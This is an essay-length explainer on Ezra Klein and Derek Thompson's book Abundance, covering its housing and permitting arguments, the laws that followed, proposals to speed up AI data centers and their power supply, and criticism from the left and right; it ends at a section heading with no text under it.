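# Klein and Thompson's abundance agenda and AI policy

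## What "Abundance" argues

*Abundance* is a March 2025 book by the American journalists Ezra Klein of The New York Times and Derek Thompson, then of The Atlantic. It examines why a rich country, and especially its Democratic-run states and cities, builds so few homes, power plants and railways. Their program, called the abundance agenda, is to increase the supply of housing, energy, infrastructure and inventions by removing barriers to building and strengthening government. The agenda bears on artificial intelligence because AI runs on computers in data centers, which need land, permits and, in the largest cases, as much electricity as a city.

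Klein and Thompson (2025) argue in *Abundance* that to have the future Americans want, the country must build and invent more of what it needs. They call today's shortages "chosen scarcities", the results of policy and therefore open to change. They want more housing, transportation, energy and health care, but not more of what they think the United States already has plenty of, such as cheap televisions. They don't offer a list of bills. Farrell points out in *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having* that the book begins and ends with a question, "Can we solve our problems with supply?", which readers can ask about one policy field after another.

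### Origins

Klein made an early version of this argument in a September 2021 New York Times column titled "The Economic Mistake Democrats Are Finally Confronting". He called the position supply-side progressivism. Others call it supply-side liberalism, a term the economist Miles Kimball coined for a blog in 2012. Both names refer to the view that achieving liberal goals requires producing more essential goods, not only subsidizing people to buy them. The term "supply side" was deliberately borrowed from Republicans, who had used it since the 1970s for tax cuts that would supposedly pay for themselves. Klein and Thompson reject that claim but keep the interest in production, and add that government has to supply or pay for things that markets won't provide on their own.

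Thompson named the agenda in January 2022 in The Atlantic's *A Simple Plan to Solve All of America’s Problems*. The essay opens with a long line for a COVID test on a cold afternoon, then turns to shortages of doctors, homes, college places and clean power. As an example, Thompson wrote that New York City built and opened 28 subway stations between 1900 and 1904, but a century later took about 17 years to open three along Second Avenue. He wanted to combine the left's concern for human welfare, libertarians' suspicion of bad rules, and the right's ambition for national greatness. He later described the piece as a manifesto. In an interview, Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals*, Thompson said that the idea at first covered mainly medical supplies, housing and energy, and that it grew to include science and technology only during the reporting for the book.

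### Subsidies for scarce goods

For decades Democrats concentrated on helping people pay for what they need, with housing vouchers for rent, Pell Grants for college, and the Affordable Care Act for insurance. Klein and Thompson support these programs, but they argue that such help mostly raises prices when supply can't grow. Suppose a city allows no new apartments and gives every renter an extra $200 a month. The renters bid against one another for the same apartments, rents climb, and landlords end up with most of the money. If the city allows construction, the same $200 leads developers to build more apartments, and more people get a home.

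*Abundance* cites steep price increases in housing, health insurance and college. The median home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and six times in 2020. The average premium for a family health plan through an employer rose from $5,791 in 1999 to $23,968 in 2023. Yearly tuition and fees at public colleges went from $394 in 1970 to $11,310 in 2023. These figures don't establish why prices rose, and insurance and tuition may well have risen for reasons that have little to do with restricted supply.

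The argument is better supported for housing, where both quantities and prices indicate a shortage. Klein and Thompson report that the United States has about 425 dwellings per thousand people, against an average of 470 in the developed world and nearly 600 in France and Italy. Milam (2025), in *Book Review*, retells their comparison of homelessness to musical chairs. With ten players and ten chairs, even a player on crutches finds a seat, but with nine chairs, that player is probably the one left standing. In their account, the number of homes determines how many people must lose one, and addiction, illness and unemployment help explain which people do.

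### Veto points

To explain why supply stopped responding, Klein and Thompson go back to the decades after the Second World War, when Americans built quickly and polluted their air and water in the process. Around 1970, Congress and the states passed environmental laws in response, and local governments tightened their control of land. Each rule added to permitting, the reviews and approvals a project needs before construction can start. Many also created a veto point, a stage at which one body, group or lawsuit can stop or delay a project.

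Zoning is the most familiar restriction on building. A local government decides what may stand on each piece of land. Where the code allows only single-family houses, an apartment building is illegal unless officials change the rule or grant an exception, and neighbors can fight either decision. Klein and Thompson observe that in San Francisco, lawn signs welcoming everyone stand in areas zoned for single-family houses, where residents organize against new homes.

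The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), passed in 1970, makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they act or approve a project. An agency can use a categorical exclusion for types of action it has already found harmless. Other projects need an environmental assessment, and those with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. NEPA allows an agency to go ahead with a harmful project once it has studied and disclosed the damage. The law becomes a veto point through the courts, because opponents can sue on the ground that the study left something out, and a judge can hold up the project until the agency redoes the study. Agencies that expect a lawsuit therefore have a strong incentive to write longer studies.

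Liberals invented this kind of lawsuit, and at first it worked. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and a generation of young lawyers sued government agencies to make them enforce the law. Klein and Thompson credit laws and lawsuits together with cutting emissions of many pollutants by 80 percent, according to *Notes on Abundance*, a chapter-by-chapter summary by the computer scientist Gasarch. But anyone can use the same procedures, and a rule that once let residents stop a highway now lets them stop nearby affordable housing or a solar farm. Cases to enforce federal laws rose from 3 per 100,000 Americans in 1967 to 13 in 1976 and 40 in 2014, according to Klein and Thompson. They draw on the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who criticizes what he calls the "procedure fetish", the belief that government earns its legitimacy more by following procedure than by getting results.

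Public projects also have to serve many goals at once, a problem Klein named "everything-bagel liberalism", after the bagel with every topping. The book's chief example is the $39 billion that the Biden administration offered companies to build semiconductor factories in the United States. American factories had lost the industry partly because of their higher costs, yet applicants had to describe plans for disadvantaged workers, child care, small and minority-owned suppliers, climate responsibility and community investment. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, argued that a new factory needed 7,000 to 9,000 construction workers when almost no one in the building trades was out of work, so companies would have to recruit women, which meant providing child care. That is a good defense of the child care condition, but a weaker one of the advice to split supply contracts so that small firms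 could bid.

Klein and Thompson argue that all this process gradually wore down state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Since 1960, federal spending has grown more than fivefold after inflation, while the civilian workforce has stayed at about 2 million. Heidi Marston, who ran the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority until 2022, told them that the agency drew on 38 funding sources, each with audits every year or two. Klein and Thompson want a government with more skill and more discretion, unlike Elon Musk, who campaigned to shrink the federal bureaucracy. Commonweal quotes them as saying Musk is "slashing what government does rather than reimagining what it can do."

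### A railway and a highway

California has spent decades trying to build high-speed rail. Construction began in the Central Valley, which puzzled many Californians because far fewer people live there than around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Klein and Thompson trace the decision to the terms of a grant. When the state applied for money under the 2009 federal stimulus law, the Obama administration favored bids that would improve the air in poor communities. The Central Valley is poorer and more polluted than the coast, so the $3 billion in funding went there.

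A line in the Central Valley will attract fewer passengers than one near the big cities, which will weaken political support and leave less money to finish it. If the railway never opens, it won't take any cars off the road, so the condition meant to clean the air may leave California's air dirtier than a transport grant without that condition would have. Starting in Los Angeles would have brought other problems, including more expensive land and many more neighbors able to sue.

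The book uses a highway repair in Philadelphia as an example of how quickly government can build. In 2023 a tanker truck crashed and brought down part of Interstate 95, one of the main roads of the East Coast. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, treated the collapse as an emergency and waived many of the usual rules, and crews reopened the road in days instead of months. Klein and Thompson ask why a government that can do this in an emergency can't do it more often. Gasarch notes that contracts without competitive bidding save time but make corruption easier, and that the safety rules that slow construction also protect workers. The repair was also easier in one respect than building something new. It restored a road that everyone already used, on land the state already had, so no one had to accept new development nearby.

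### Invention and deployment

The last two chapters before the conclusion turn from obstacles such as zoning to science funding, which they argue is too cautious. Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian-born scientist, spent years working on mRNA, the molecule behind the leading COVID-19 vaccines, but couldn't get grants because the idea seemed too unlikely to work. She later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Klein and Thompson see her career as a symptom of a wider problem. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, which pay for much of American research, prefer established scientists and safe proposals, and the NIH expects small proof-of-concept experiments before it commits substantial funding. By the book's figures, paperwork takes up about 40 percent of a typical professor's time. *notes on abundance*, by jmoiron, highlights the book's phrase "doomed to succeed" for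 the resulting research, which is so cautious that it mostly confirms what scientists already know.

Their model of a better funder is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It spends about $4 billion a year, a tenth of the NIH budget, and lets individual program managers choose scientists and set them to work together. It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown in science comes from bad funding. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Abundance*, Klein and Thompson also accept the rival explanation that researchers solved the easier problems first and those that remain are harder.

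Klein and Thompson criticize what they call the eureka myth, the notion that progress consists of bright ideas, and argue that it also depends on producing what has been discovered. Penicillin was a chance discovery, and it became a medicine for millions only after the US government organized its production during the Second World War. Americans also invented the solar cell, but other countries later overtook the United States at making it. Such a loss grows over time because manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply by making a lot of it.

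Operation Warp Speed, the federal COVID-19 vaccine program of 2020, is Klein and Thompson's example of deployment done well. Officials backed three types of vaccine because no one knew which would work. They used "push" funding, money paid in advance, and "pull" funding, a promise to buy the product if it succeeded, so that companies could build factories before they had an approved vaccine. They also sped up approvals, helped set up 27 manufacturing facilities and relied on private firms such as UPS and FedEx for delivery. According to figures Milam takes from the book, the government spent less than $40 billion, and vaccines saved 10 to 20 million lives in their first year. The estimate of lives saved covers vaccination worldwide, not just the American program's contribution, but the program would be cheap even if it accounted for only a small fraction of those lives.

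Warp Speed worked by helping private companies, whereas BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, saved money on new trains by bringing expertise in-house. jmoiron, a software engineer, asks how officials can know in advance which approach a problem needs. Klein and Thompson advise finding the bottleneck first and then choosing the tool. That is sensible, but it requires officials who can tell one bottleneck from another, and Klein and Thompson themselves argue that the state lacks this kind of capacity.

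### AI in the book

Artificial intelligence takes up little of *Abundance*. It first appears on the third page, in a scene set in 2050. Clean energy is almost free, drones deliver medicines made in orbit, and a friend's family is leaving for another weekend away. In this future, AI, labor rights and economic reforms have together reduced poverty and let most people finish a week's work in a few days without losing pay. Klein and Thompson write that AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity, "and so its profits are ..."

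The "so" in that sentence gives a reason why the profits ought to be shared, but the scene names no tax, ownership rule or labor law that would share them. Elsewhere in the introduction, Klein and Thompson warn that new technologies could speed up "inequality and despair" unless just policies and institutions surround them. They thus present sharing as a political task, not as something AI would bring about by itself. Critics have nonetheless focused on the scene. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* treats widely shared AI wealth as the mechanism on which the imagined future depends.

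Klein and Thompson use AI companies as evidence in their chapter on cities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all a short distance from one another in California, although their algorithms run on "off-site server farms" and the companies could in theory be anywhere. Klein and Thompson conclude that inventive people need to be near each other, so expensive housing in the Bay Area keeps others out of the places where opportunity is greatest. They focus on where engineers live, mentioning the server farms only in passing and not discussing who might have to live beside them.

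The passage closest to later debates comes in a discussion of bottlenecks in the fifth chapter, "Deploy". Gasarch summarizes it as saying that AI is the future and uses a great deal of energy, so the country needs more clean energy soon. SuperSummary reports that Klein and Thompson also want government to help advance AI because it may be the most important technology of the decade. Klein and Thompson say the need to stop adding carbon to the atmosphere was a large part of why they wrote the book, so a data center running on gas would meet AI's demand for power but not their climate goal.

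### The record on housing

The agenda first became law in housing. In June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that removed obstacles to new homes by rolling back the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), the state's counterpart to NEPA. He had pushed both bills through the legislature. Newsom said, "It really is about abundance," and mentioned Klein by name.

A year later Congress passed the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act by unusually wide margins, 85–5 in the Senate on June 22, 2026, and 358–32 in the House the next day. The Real Estate Roundtable reported that President Trump refused to sign it in protest at the Senate's failure to pass an unrelated bill. It became law without his signature on July 11.

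Several of the act's provisions closely resemble what the book argues for. The act widens the categorical exclusions under NEPA for federally assisted housing and lets state, local and tribal governments conduct more of the reviews. It repeals a 1974 rule that required every manufactured home to have a permanent steel chassis, even if the home would never move again. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) must publish guidelines for single-staircase apartment buildings of up to six stories, which fit on smaller lots; model codes generally require two staircases above three stories. The California Senate Office of Research's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) summarizes these provisions and explains the law's financial incentives. A fund of $200 million a year for five years will reward local governments that improve their housing supply. Some expensive cities and urban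 counties will gain or lose part of an existing federal grant depending on whether their rate of homebuilding rises or falls.

One of the best-known provisions restricts who may buy houses and has little to do with supply. Investors that control 350 or more single-family homes may not buy more, with some exceptions, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation or three times the purchase price, according to the law firm Orrick's *House passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, clearing bill for president* (2026). Such investors hold only a small share of the market.

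The act is five months old, so it is too early to count the homes it has added, but its limits are already clear. The California Senate Office of Research expects the NEPA changes to do little in California, because projects there must still comply with CEQA, which is often stricter. The 2025 rollback evidently left much of CEQA in place. Elsewhere the obstacle is zoning. The federal government generally can't make a local government change its zoning or approve a project, so the model zoning rules that HUD will publish are advisory, and a city that doesn't want to grow risks losing at most $1 million in grant money.

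## The case for applying the agenda to AI

Many supporters of the abundance agenda think old rules keep builders from meeting growing demand for data centers, much as they do for homes. Some also hope that AI's need for electricity will help clean energy, or expect AI to make construction and competent government more valuable. These arguments rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept one without the others.

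### Power for data centers

In *Compute in America* (2024), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, set the goals of building AI computers in the United States, powering them with new energy technologies, and protecting the AI models on them from theft. Training GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly took about 30 megawatts, roughly what 25,000 American households use. The Institute for Progress forecast that by 2030 the largest clusters, groups of chips that work together, would need about a million chips and 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear plants. Worldwide, it expected AI data centers to add more than 130 gigawatts of demand in five years, about as much as Japan uses. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at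 about $670 billion in one year, or about 2 percent of GDP.

The American grid is growing far more slowly than that. Companies built about 4,000 miles of transmission line in 2013 but closer to 500 a year by early 2025, and a new line takes 10 years on average, according to the Institute for Progress. Permitting a project that needs a high-level environmental review takes an average of four years, according to the American Conservation Coalition (2025), a conservative environmental group. An AI company loses more money by waiting than by paying high prices for power. Electricity is only about 5 percent of the cost of owning and running an AI data center because the chips are so expensive, and the chips are useful for only about four years. In Oregon, developers who wanted to turn a closed tile factory into a data center learned that the local power company would first need an extensive study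 of its lines, so they decided to build their own power source instead.

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", areas where the federal government would help companies quickly build data center clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. It worries that companies will otherwise build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which offer cheap fuel and state investment. Sites could include retiring coal plants, places with nuclear power, and federal land, where local governments have little control. New categorical exclusions would shorten reviews under NEPA. The president would also use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defense, to put data centers ahead of other customers for turbines and transformers.

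In return, AI companies would have to protect their models against hackers working for foreign states. The Institute argues that companies racing one another spend too little on security, because any company that takes the time to do security properly risks falling behind. Quicker access to power would make the expense worthwhile. A cluster built at home gives little strategic advantage if a rival can steal the models trained on it, so this condition serves the program's own purpose, unlike many of the conditions that Klein and Thompson criticize in the semiconductor subsidies.

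The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the federal government by a right-leaning think tank, includes the same zones but goes further on environmental law. The foundation wanted national security exemptions under the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and NEPA. It also wanted to remove the clean energy requirement from President Biden's January 2025 order opening federal land to data centers. The Institute for Progress objected to that requirement too, arguing that gas turbines would have to supply much of the power in the near term. To show the urgency, the foundation said that China had added 429 gigawatts to its grid in 2024, while American electricity generation had barely grown since 2008.

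Several of these ideas entered the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Sidley's *White House AI Action Plan Signals Environmental Regulation Reform for Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists new categorical exclusions for data centers, a search for federal sites with room for data centers and their power plants, and a possible nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. Another law firm, Mitchell Williams, also lists wider use of FAST-41, which coordinates federal agencies' reviews of a project. Trump ordered agencies to begin much of this the same month. He told them to speed up endangered species consultations, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*, whereas the foundation had asked for an exemption.

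The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) says the plan reflects many recommendations by Thomas Hochman, the think tank's director of infrastructure policy, such as faster permits and federal land. The think tank's influence is hard to measure because Biden had already offered federal land. A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reported progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, but work on infrastructure and energy was still unfinished.

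The case for changing federal rules is stronger for power lines than for data centers. A privately funded data center on private land may need no federal approval, in which case it needs no NEPA review. Faster permits also wouldn't fix the shortage of gas turbines. The Institute for Progress reported that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out its production beyond 2030.

### AI demand and clean energy

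Thompson hopes AI's demand for power will lead to more than new gas plants. On Possible, a podcast hosted by the technology investor Reid Hoffman, he said AI's energy demands could be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy." In the same answer, he called it "really depressing" that the White House was trying to gut the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidized clean energy. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to the abundance movement, reprinted the permitting remark in a collection meant to show the movement's closeness to the technology industry.

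The argument is that AI companies need a lot of electricity soon, and that politicians who ignored climate advocates will listen to rich companies whose work they consider vital to national security. To satisfy those companies, Congress and federal agencies will have to make power plants and transmission lines easier to permit. Developers of solar farms, geothermal wells and reactors can then use the easier rules too, even after the data centers are finished.

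Politicians did listen. Trump issued his order, and Congress passed a broad permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which he signed on December 3, 2026. But many of the people who cited AI to argue for reform wanted more than clean energy. In September 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation and its allies wrote to congressional leaders that demand from AI, manufacturing and industrial growth required new energy production, transmission lines and pipelines. IPAA, a trade association of oil and gas producers, published the text as *Permitting Reform Coalition Letter with the Foundation for American Innovation*. The foundation had earlier proposed moving lawyers from federal renewable energy offices to AI infrastructure, which would make AI projects compete with clean energy for permitting staff.

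Technology companies have signed large contracts for clean power. Microsoft agreed to buy all the output of a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years at an above-market price. Amazon invested $500 million in X-energy, which designs small reactors, and by December 2024 Meta had contracts with solar and storage projects for more than 1.2 gigawatts. Lambermont told Congress in May 2025 that Google had a deal with another small-reactor company, Kairos Power, and that Meta was seeking bids for 1 to 4 gigawatts of nuclear power beside its data centers (*Testimony of Paige Lambermont*). Buyers who care little about the price of electricity help a technology that is still expensive. Utilities in Utah, by contrast, gave up on a small-reactor project after its developer raised the price by half.

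However, companies in a hurry have good reason to choose gas, and those that will pay extra for a reactor in the 2030s will also pay extra for on-site gas power today. A large gas plant can be ready in as little as three years. Connecting to clean power through the grid takes more than two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*. The Institute for Progress expected gas to be the main source of new power for AI in the near term, and Lambermont describes gas plants being built beside a data center park in Ohio.

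Trump's tax law of July 2025 then cut clean energy subsidies, though parts of the 2022 law survived, including support for nuclear power. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who favors building more energy infrastructure, doubts that the wind and solar subsidies achieved much. He told the Center on Global Energy Policy's podcast in August 2026 that solar panels were already cheap when the law passed, so the money went largely to projects that companies would have built anyway. The forecasts of lower emissions assumed that the country would also solve its transmission problems, and it didn't. Yglesias considers transmission and grid connection the most important problems left to solve.

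If he is right, slow approvals hold back wind and solar more than the loss of subsidies does, which supports Thompson's emphasis on permitting. Still, the subsidy cuts make clean power more expensive relative to gas just as companies are choosing between them. Yglesias also warned progressives against blocking data centers or capping electricity rates, because Americans pay for new power plants and lines through those rates. He agreed when his host, Jason Bordoff, compared such a cap to a rent freeze, which pleases tenants now but discourages new housing.

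Clean energy may do better over a longer period. A gas plant takes about 20 years to pay for itself, while a data center's owner can reconsider the power supply each time it replaces its short-lived chips. The Institute for Progress sees particular promise in advanced geothermal energy, in which drillers fracture hot rock, pump in cold water and generate electricity from the hot water that comes back up. One injection well and two production wells could supply about 10 megawatts, so a 5-gigawatt cluster would need 1,500 wells. Oil and gas companies drilled far more than that in each major American shale region over five years. But one company's pilot project had produced only 3.5 megawatts when the Institute wrote. Thompson's argument is more convincing for the power plants of the 2030s than for those that serve data centers opening now.

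### Construction and government as bottlenecks

Samuel Hammond, the Foundation for American Innovation's chief economist, gives a reason to build that applies however much electricity AI uses. In testimony quoted by the Revolving Door Project, he told the House science committee that AI will automate large amounts of knowledge work, which would make physical industries such as energy and manufacturing "the final determinant of a country's competitive edge." For example, if AI could design a new reactor in an afternoon, how soon it was built would depend on the license, the parts and the construction crew.

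The foundation's submission applies this reasoning to the competition with China. Over the past 40 years, the United States has specialized in software, finance, law and higher education, the fields the foundation thinks AI is most likely to disrupt, while losing much of its manufacturing. The foundation therefore wants to deregulate energy, construction, transportation and health care. It also cites a forecast that by 2030 robots will be able to assemble a car from written instructions. Such robots would relieve the shortage of construction workers, but builders would still need land, materials and permits, so slow approvals could matter even more.

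Government could also become a bottleneck. The foundation expects that the courts could be overwhelmed by cheap AI lawyers, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by AI-designed drugs, and agencies drafting rules by AI-written comments. It considers these dangers manageable only if government adopts AI as fast as the private sector does.

Klein gave a similar account in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025). The economist Tyler Cowen asked him how Washington should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and suggested laying off federal employees as an early step. Klein answered that government must first decide what it wants AI to do. He expected AI to produce much more of something, which would overwhelm a bottleneck somewhere. If AI finds many more promising drugs, for example, researchers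 will need more laboratory animals and trial volunteers. He thought some parts of the Department of Energy might become less important and the ability to issue permits more important.

Cowen replied that Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, had eight people at the peak of its innovation, and that much of government could run with far fewer people. Klein accepted this in theory but wanted to see the AI working before anyone lost a job to it. He agreed that civil service rules make it much too hard to hire, fire and reorganize, and he wanted officials to have more power to do all three.

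Klein and the foundation disagreed about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk. The foundation wanted DOGE to lead the adoption of AI across federal agencies. Klein thought DOGE was firing people indiscriminately, including Consumer Financial Protection Bureau staff who recovered money for scam victims, just as AI was about to make scams easier.

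### Rules for AI models

A government can make data centers easier to build and still regulate the models that run in them. The Foundation for American Innovation favors some of both. It proposed requiring companies that develop models well beyond the current state of the art to disclose information to the federal government. After the AI Action Plan came out, it wrote that AI companies shouldn't be able to withhold or delay information relevant to national security. It also supported the plan's proposal to limit some federal AI funding for states whose rules hinder AI development. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* noted that the plan didn't propose a complete moratorium on state AI regulation, and that both AI safety groups and the investor Marc Andreessen could support it.

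Overseeing AI also takes state capacity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the federal center that tests advanced models for national security risks. Derek Kaufman, founder of the advocacy group Inclusive Abundance, announced that the group had joined other organizations in endorsing more money for NIST to increase the government's capacity in AI. The Revolving Door Project cites this endorsement as evidence of the movement's ties to AI, but more money for NIST would also help the government check the companies' models.

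Klein has said more than Thompson about the risks of AI. He told Cowen that alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, concerns ordinary systems already in use as well as a future superintelligence. An agency that adopts AI has to choose the system's aims, and Klein warned that talk of efficiency can hide that choice. Thompson's remarks on Possible were about where to build data centers and how to power them. Both men want liberals to be friendlier to technology. The Revolving Door Project quotes Klein on this from half a dozen interviews, but none of those quotations mentions AI or data centers.

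Supporters also differ over how much say opponents of a project should have. The founder of the American Compute Project, a new group that promotes data centers, warns in *Introduction* that "a million veto points" can stop projects that serve the public interest. The founder also suspects that foreign adversaries welcome the opposition, and mentions that the dean of a Beijing AI institute attended an event held by Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of data centers. The dean's attendance is very weak evidence about why residents object. The Institute for Progress suggested keeping environmental reviews of classified projects confidential, which would make it harder for opponents to sue.

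Klein is less comfortable with excluding people from decisions. When Cowen asked which argument against the abundance agenda troubled him most, he named "the question of voice", which he said the agenda doesn't resolve. The people who attend hearings and file lawsuits don't represent everyone a project would affect, and the future residents of a new building are usually absent. But people need some way to say that a project will harm them, and a government that can ignore them may become abusive. Klein said a balance was necessary but admitted it was hard to know where to strike it.

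## The case against the agenda and its use for AI

Many critics of *Abundance* agree with it about housing but dispute how far its argument applies elsewhere. They also think it neglects corporate power and the distribution of wealth. These complaints are stronger when the project is a data center, because the builders are among the richest companies in the world and many neighbors don't want one.

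### Which rules should go

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, finished the book unsure what Klein and Thompson want to repeal. In Washington Monthly's *An Abundance of Ambiguity* (2025), she writes that they may want zoning reform, which she considers correct but small, or general deregulation, which she calls "deeply regressive". She cites their discussion of green energy, in which they explain that opponents use more than 60 federal laws to slow or stop wind projects. Klein and Thompson support a faster route for green projects, but then call for a change in political culture and admit that "it is not always clear how to strike the right balance." Teachout fears that financial interests could use such vague language to justify deregulation in the style of Ronald Reagan.

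Friendlier reviewers noticed the same gap. Noah Kazis praised the book's clarity in The Guardian but complained that it doesn't specify which procedural barriers to remove. Eric Levitz, in a mixed review for Vox, thought Klein and Thompson avoided saying where their proposals conflict with traditional progressive commitments.

Klein and Thompson's answer in the book, that each field has its own bottleneck, is a fair reason not to publish a list of bills, but it doesn't help with a rule that both slows construction and protects people. The historian Julian Zelizer gives an example in a review excerpted in the Revolving Door Project's *Notable Snippets from Critical Reviews of Abundance* (2025). After the Los Angeles wildfires, some experts warned against rebuilding quickly without safety rules such as a requirement for metal roofs. Such a rule makes new houses more expensive but reduces the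 damage from the next fire, and asking whether supply can solve the problem won't tell officials whether to keep it.

Zelizer also argues that rules protect the public from officials who abuse their power in the name of efficiency. Klein shares some of this worry. When critics accused him of having no theory of power, he replied in The New York Times that "there are no safe reservoirs of power", and that governments, corporations and unions all sometimes betray the national interest. In a passage quoted by People's Policy Project (2025), a left-wing think tank, he concluded that reformers should choose their allies issue by issue. But that view is also a reason to keep some of the checks that the agenda would loosen, since people who misuse power will eventually run the stronger government he wants.

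### Monopolies

Teachout also thinks the book misidentifies the cause of the problem. She writes that prosperity used to be more widespread, and that Milwaukee, Des Moines and Rockford, Illinois, were among the 25 richest metropolitan areas as recently as the mid-1960s. She attributes the change to deregulation and the concentration of business that followed, and would rather break up dominant companies than help more people move to San Francisco. Half of the ten largest American cities, many of them in Texas, already have zoning close to what Klein and Thompson want. Teachout says that costs are lower in cities with such rules but are rising as fast as elsewhere. She concedes a good deal by saying that costs are lower, since cheaper housing is much of what the book promises.

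Paul Glastris and Nate Weisberg, also writing in Washington Monthly, find monopoly in homebuilding itself. According to a Johns Hopkins University study they cite, the number of homebuilders has fallen by 65 percent since the 2007 financial crisis, and a local market that loses competition builds 11 percent fewer homes. They doubt that zoning reform achieves much. After Minneapolis ended single-family zoning in 2019, builders added only 255 homes in duplexes and triplexes, and an Urban Institute study of reforms in 1,136 cities found that they raised housing supply by just 0.8 percent within three to nine years.

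In *The Anti-Abundance Critique on Housing Is Dead Wrong*, Thompson responded to the monopoly argument by calling the experts whom antitrust writers cite. He focused on an essay that blamed large builders for high prices in Dallas. The only economic paper he found that clearly supported the theory was by Luis Quintero, who told him that problems accelerate when five or six firms build 90 percent of an area's new homes. In Dallas, the top six build about half. Among the 50 largest homebuilding markets, only Cincinnati reached the threshold, and Quintero agreed that his work was a bad fit for Dallas. A housing analyst quoted in the Dallas essay told Thompson that he blamed land-use rules, including minimum lot sizes and requirements for three-car garages.

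Thompson's reply is convincing for big cities, where the book's argument about housing is strongest. But Quintero said the most concentrated markets tend to be suburbs and small towns, and Thompson's list of large markets doesn't refute that. The analyst's list of rules may also explain why Minneapolis got so few duplexes, since a city can legalize duplexes but keep other rules that make them hard to build.

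However, the reply covers only housing. Glastris and Weisberg argue that established electric utilities dominate the regional organizations that run the grid, and can therefore keep out renewable energy even if Congress fixes permitting. Control of the grid matters more for AI than who builds houses. Part of their explanation is doubtful. They say utilities avoid renewable plants because of the high up-front cost, but they also say utilities earn guaranteed returns on capital, which ought to make an expensive plant attractive. Still, a utility that already owns gas plants has reason to resist a power line that would bring in cheaper competition.

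### Who gets the abundance

Samuel Moyn, a professor of law and history at Yale, reviewed Klein and Thompson's book for The New York Times. He found its story "arresting and well told", but thought the book occasionally read like a brief for "a few elite finance and tech bros" annoyed by red tape. In his view, the economic policies of the past few decades separated an innovative few from everyone else, and removing obstacles for the few could widen the gap. He describes the offer to everyone else as cheaper rent in cities where they cut the hair and cook the food of people who code. He would prefer a publicly controlled venture capital firm, so that the next AI company could come from Tulsa as easily as from Silicon Valley.

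Klein and Thompson want cities to be "escalators into the middle class, not penthouses for the upper class". A hairdresser gains more from lower rents in San Francisco than an engineer who can already afford to live there. When Tyler Cowen asked on Conversations with Tyler whether the agenda was mainly an elite view, Klein doubted it but said the charge was "always a little bit true". He acknowledged that much opposition to building is popular locally.

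Moyn also asks what the abundance is for, and worries that consumption will become an end in itself. This objection is weaker, because the future Klein and Thompson imagine includes much more free time, not only more goods.

In *What the “Abundance Agenda” Leaves Out*, the policy analyst Matt Bruenig (2025) sees plenty of merit in the book but thinks it groups together problems that have little in common except a link to growth. Slow construction and timid science funding, for instance, need different remedies. His larger objection is about distribution. Klein and Thompson write that they "aspire to more than parceling out the present". Bruenig replies that parceling out the present matters, and that the institutions that do it now will also divide up the future. For example, the US government supported electric cars and rockets without asking who would own the results. In Bruenig's account,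 this made Elon Musk the richest man in the world, who then bought a major communications platform and gained power over the government itself.

Klein and Thompson also support redistribution, and a government can combine it with more building. But Bruenig's objection is hard to answer for AI. More apartments lower rents for tenants no matter who owns the buildings, whereas an AI system that replaces workers may mainly enrich its owners, and building data centers faster would not change that.

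### Objections from the right

In The Wall Street Journal, Barton Swaim criticized Klein and Thompson for seeming dismissive of American conservatism and found their ideas remote from ordinary people's lives. William Voegeli makes a fuller conservative argument in the Claremont Review of Books. He agrees that veto points have paralyzed Democratic states, but says they exist because Democratic constituencies want them. He argues that those groups would give up their vetoes only for large political gains, which couldn't arrive until well after the reforms.

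Voegeli doubts that the gains would be large in any case. A temporary expansion of the child tax credit in 2021 faced no permitting delays and helped cut child poverty from 9.7 percent to 5.2 percent in a year, but voters hardly noticed. He adds that unless government builds millions of homes itself, housing will become plentiful only if developers get rich, which many progressives find hard to accept.

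Democrats have since done some of what he thought unlikely. They voted for California's 2025 rollback of environmental reviews and for the federal housing act of 2026 before seeing any electoral reward. It is unclear whether voters will reward them, and the tax credit is a discouraging precedent.

### AI companies and the argument for building

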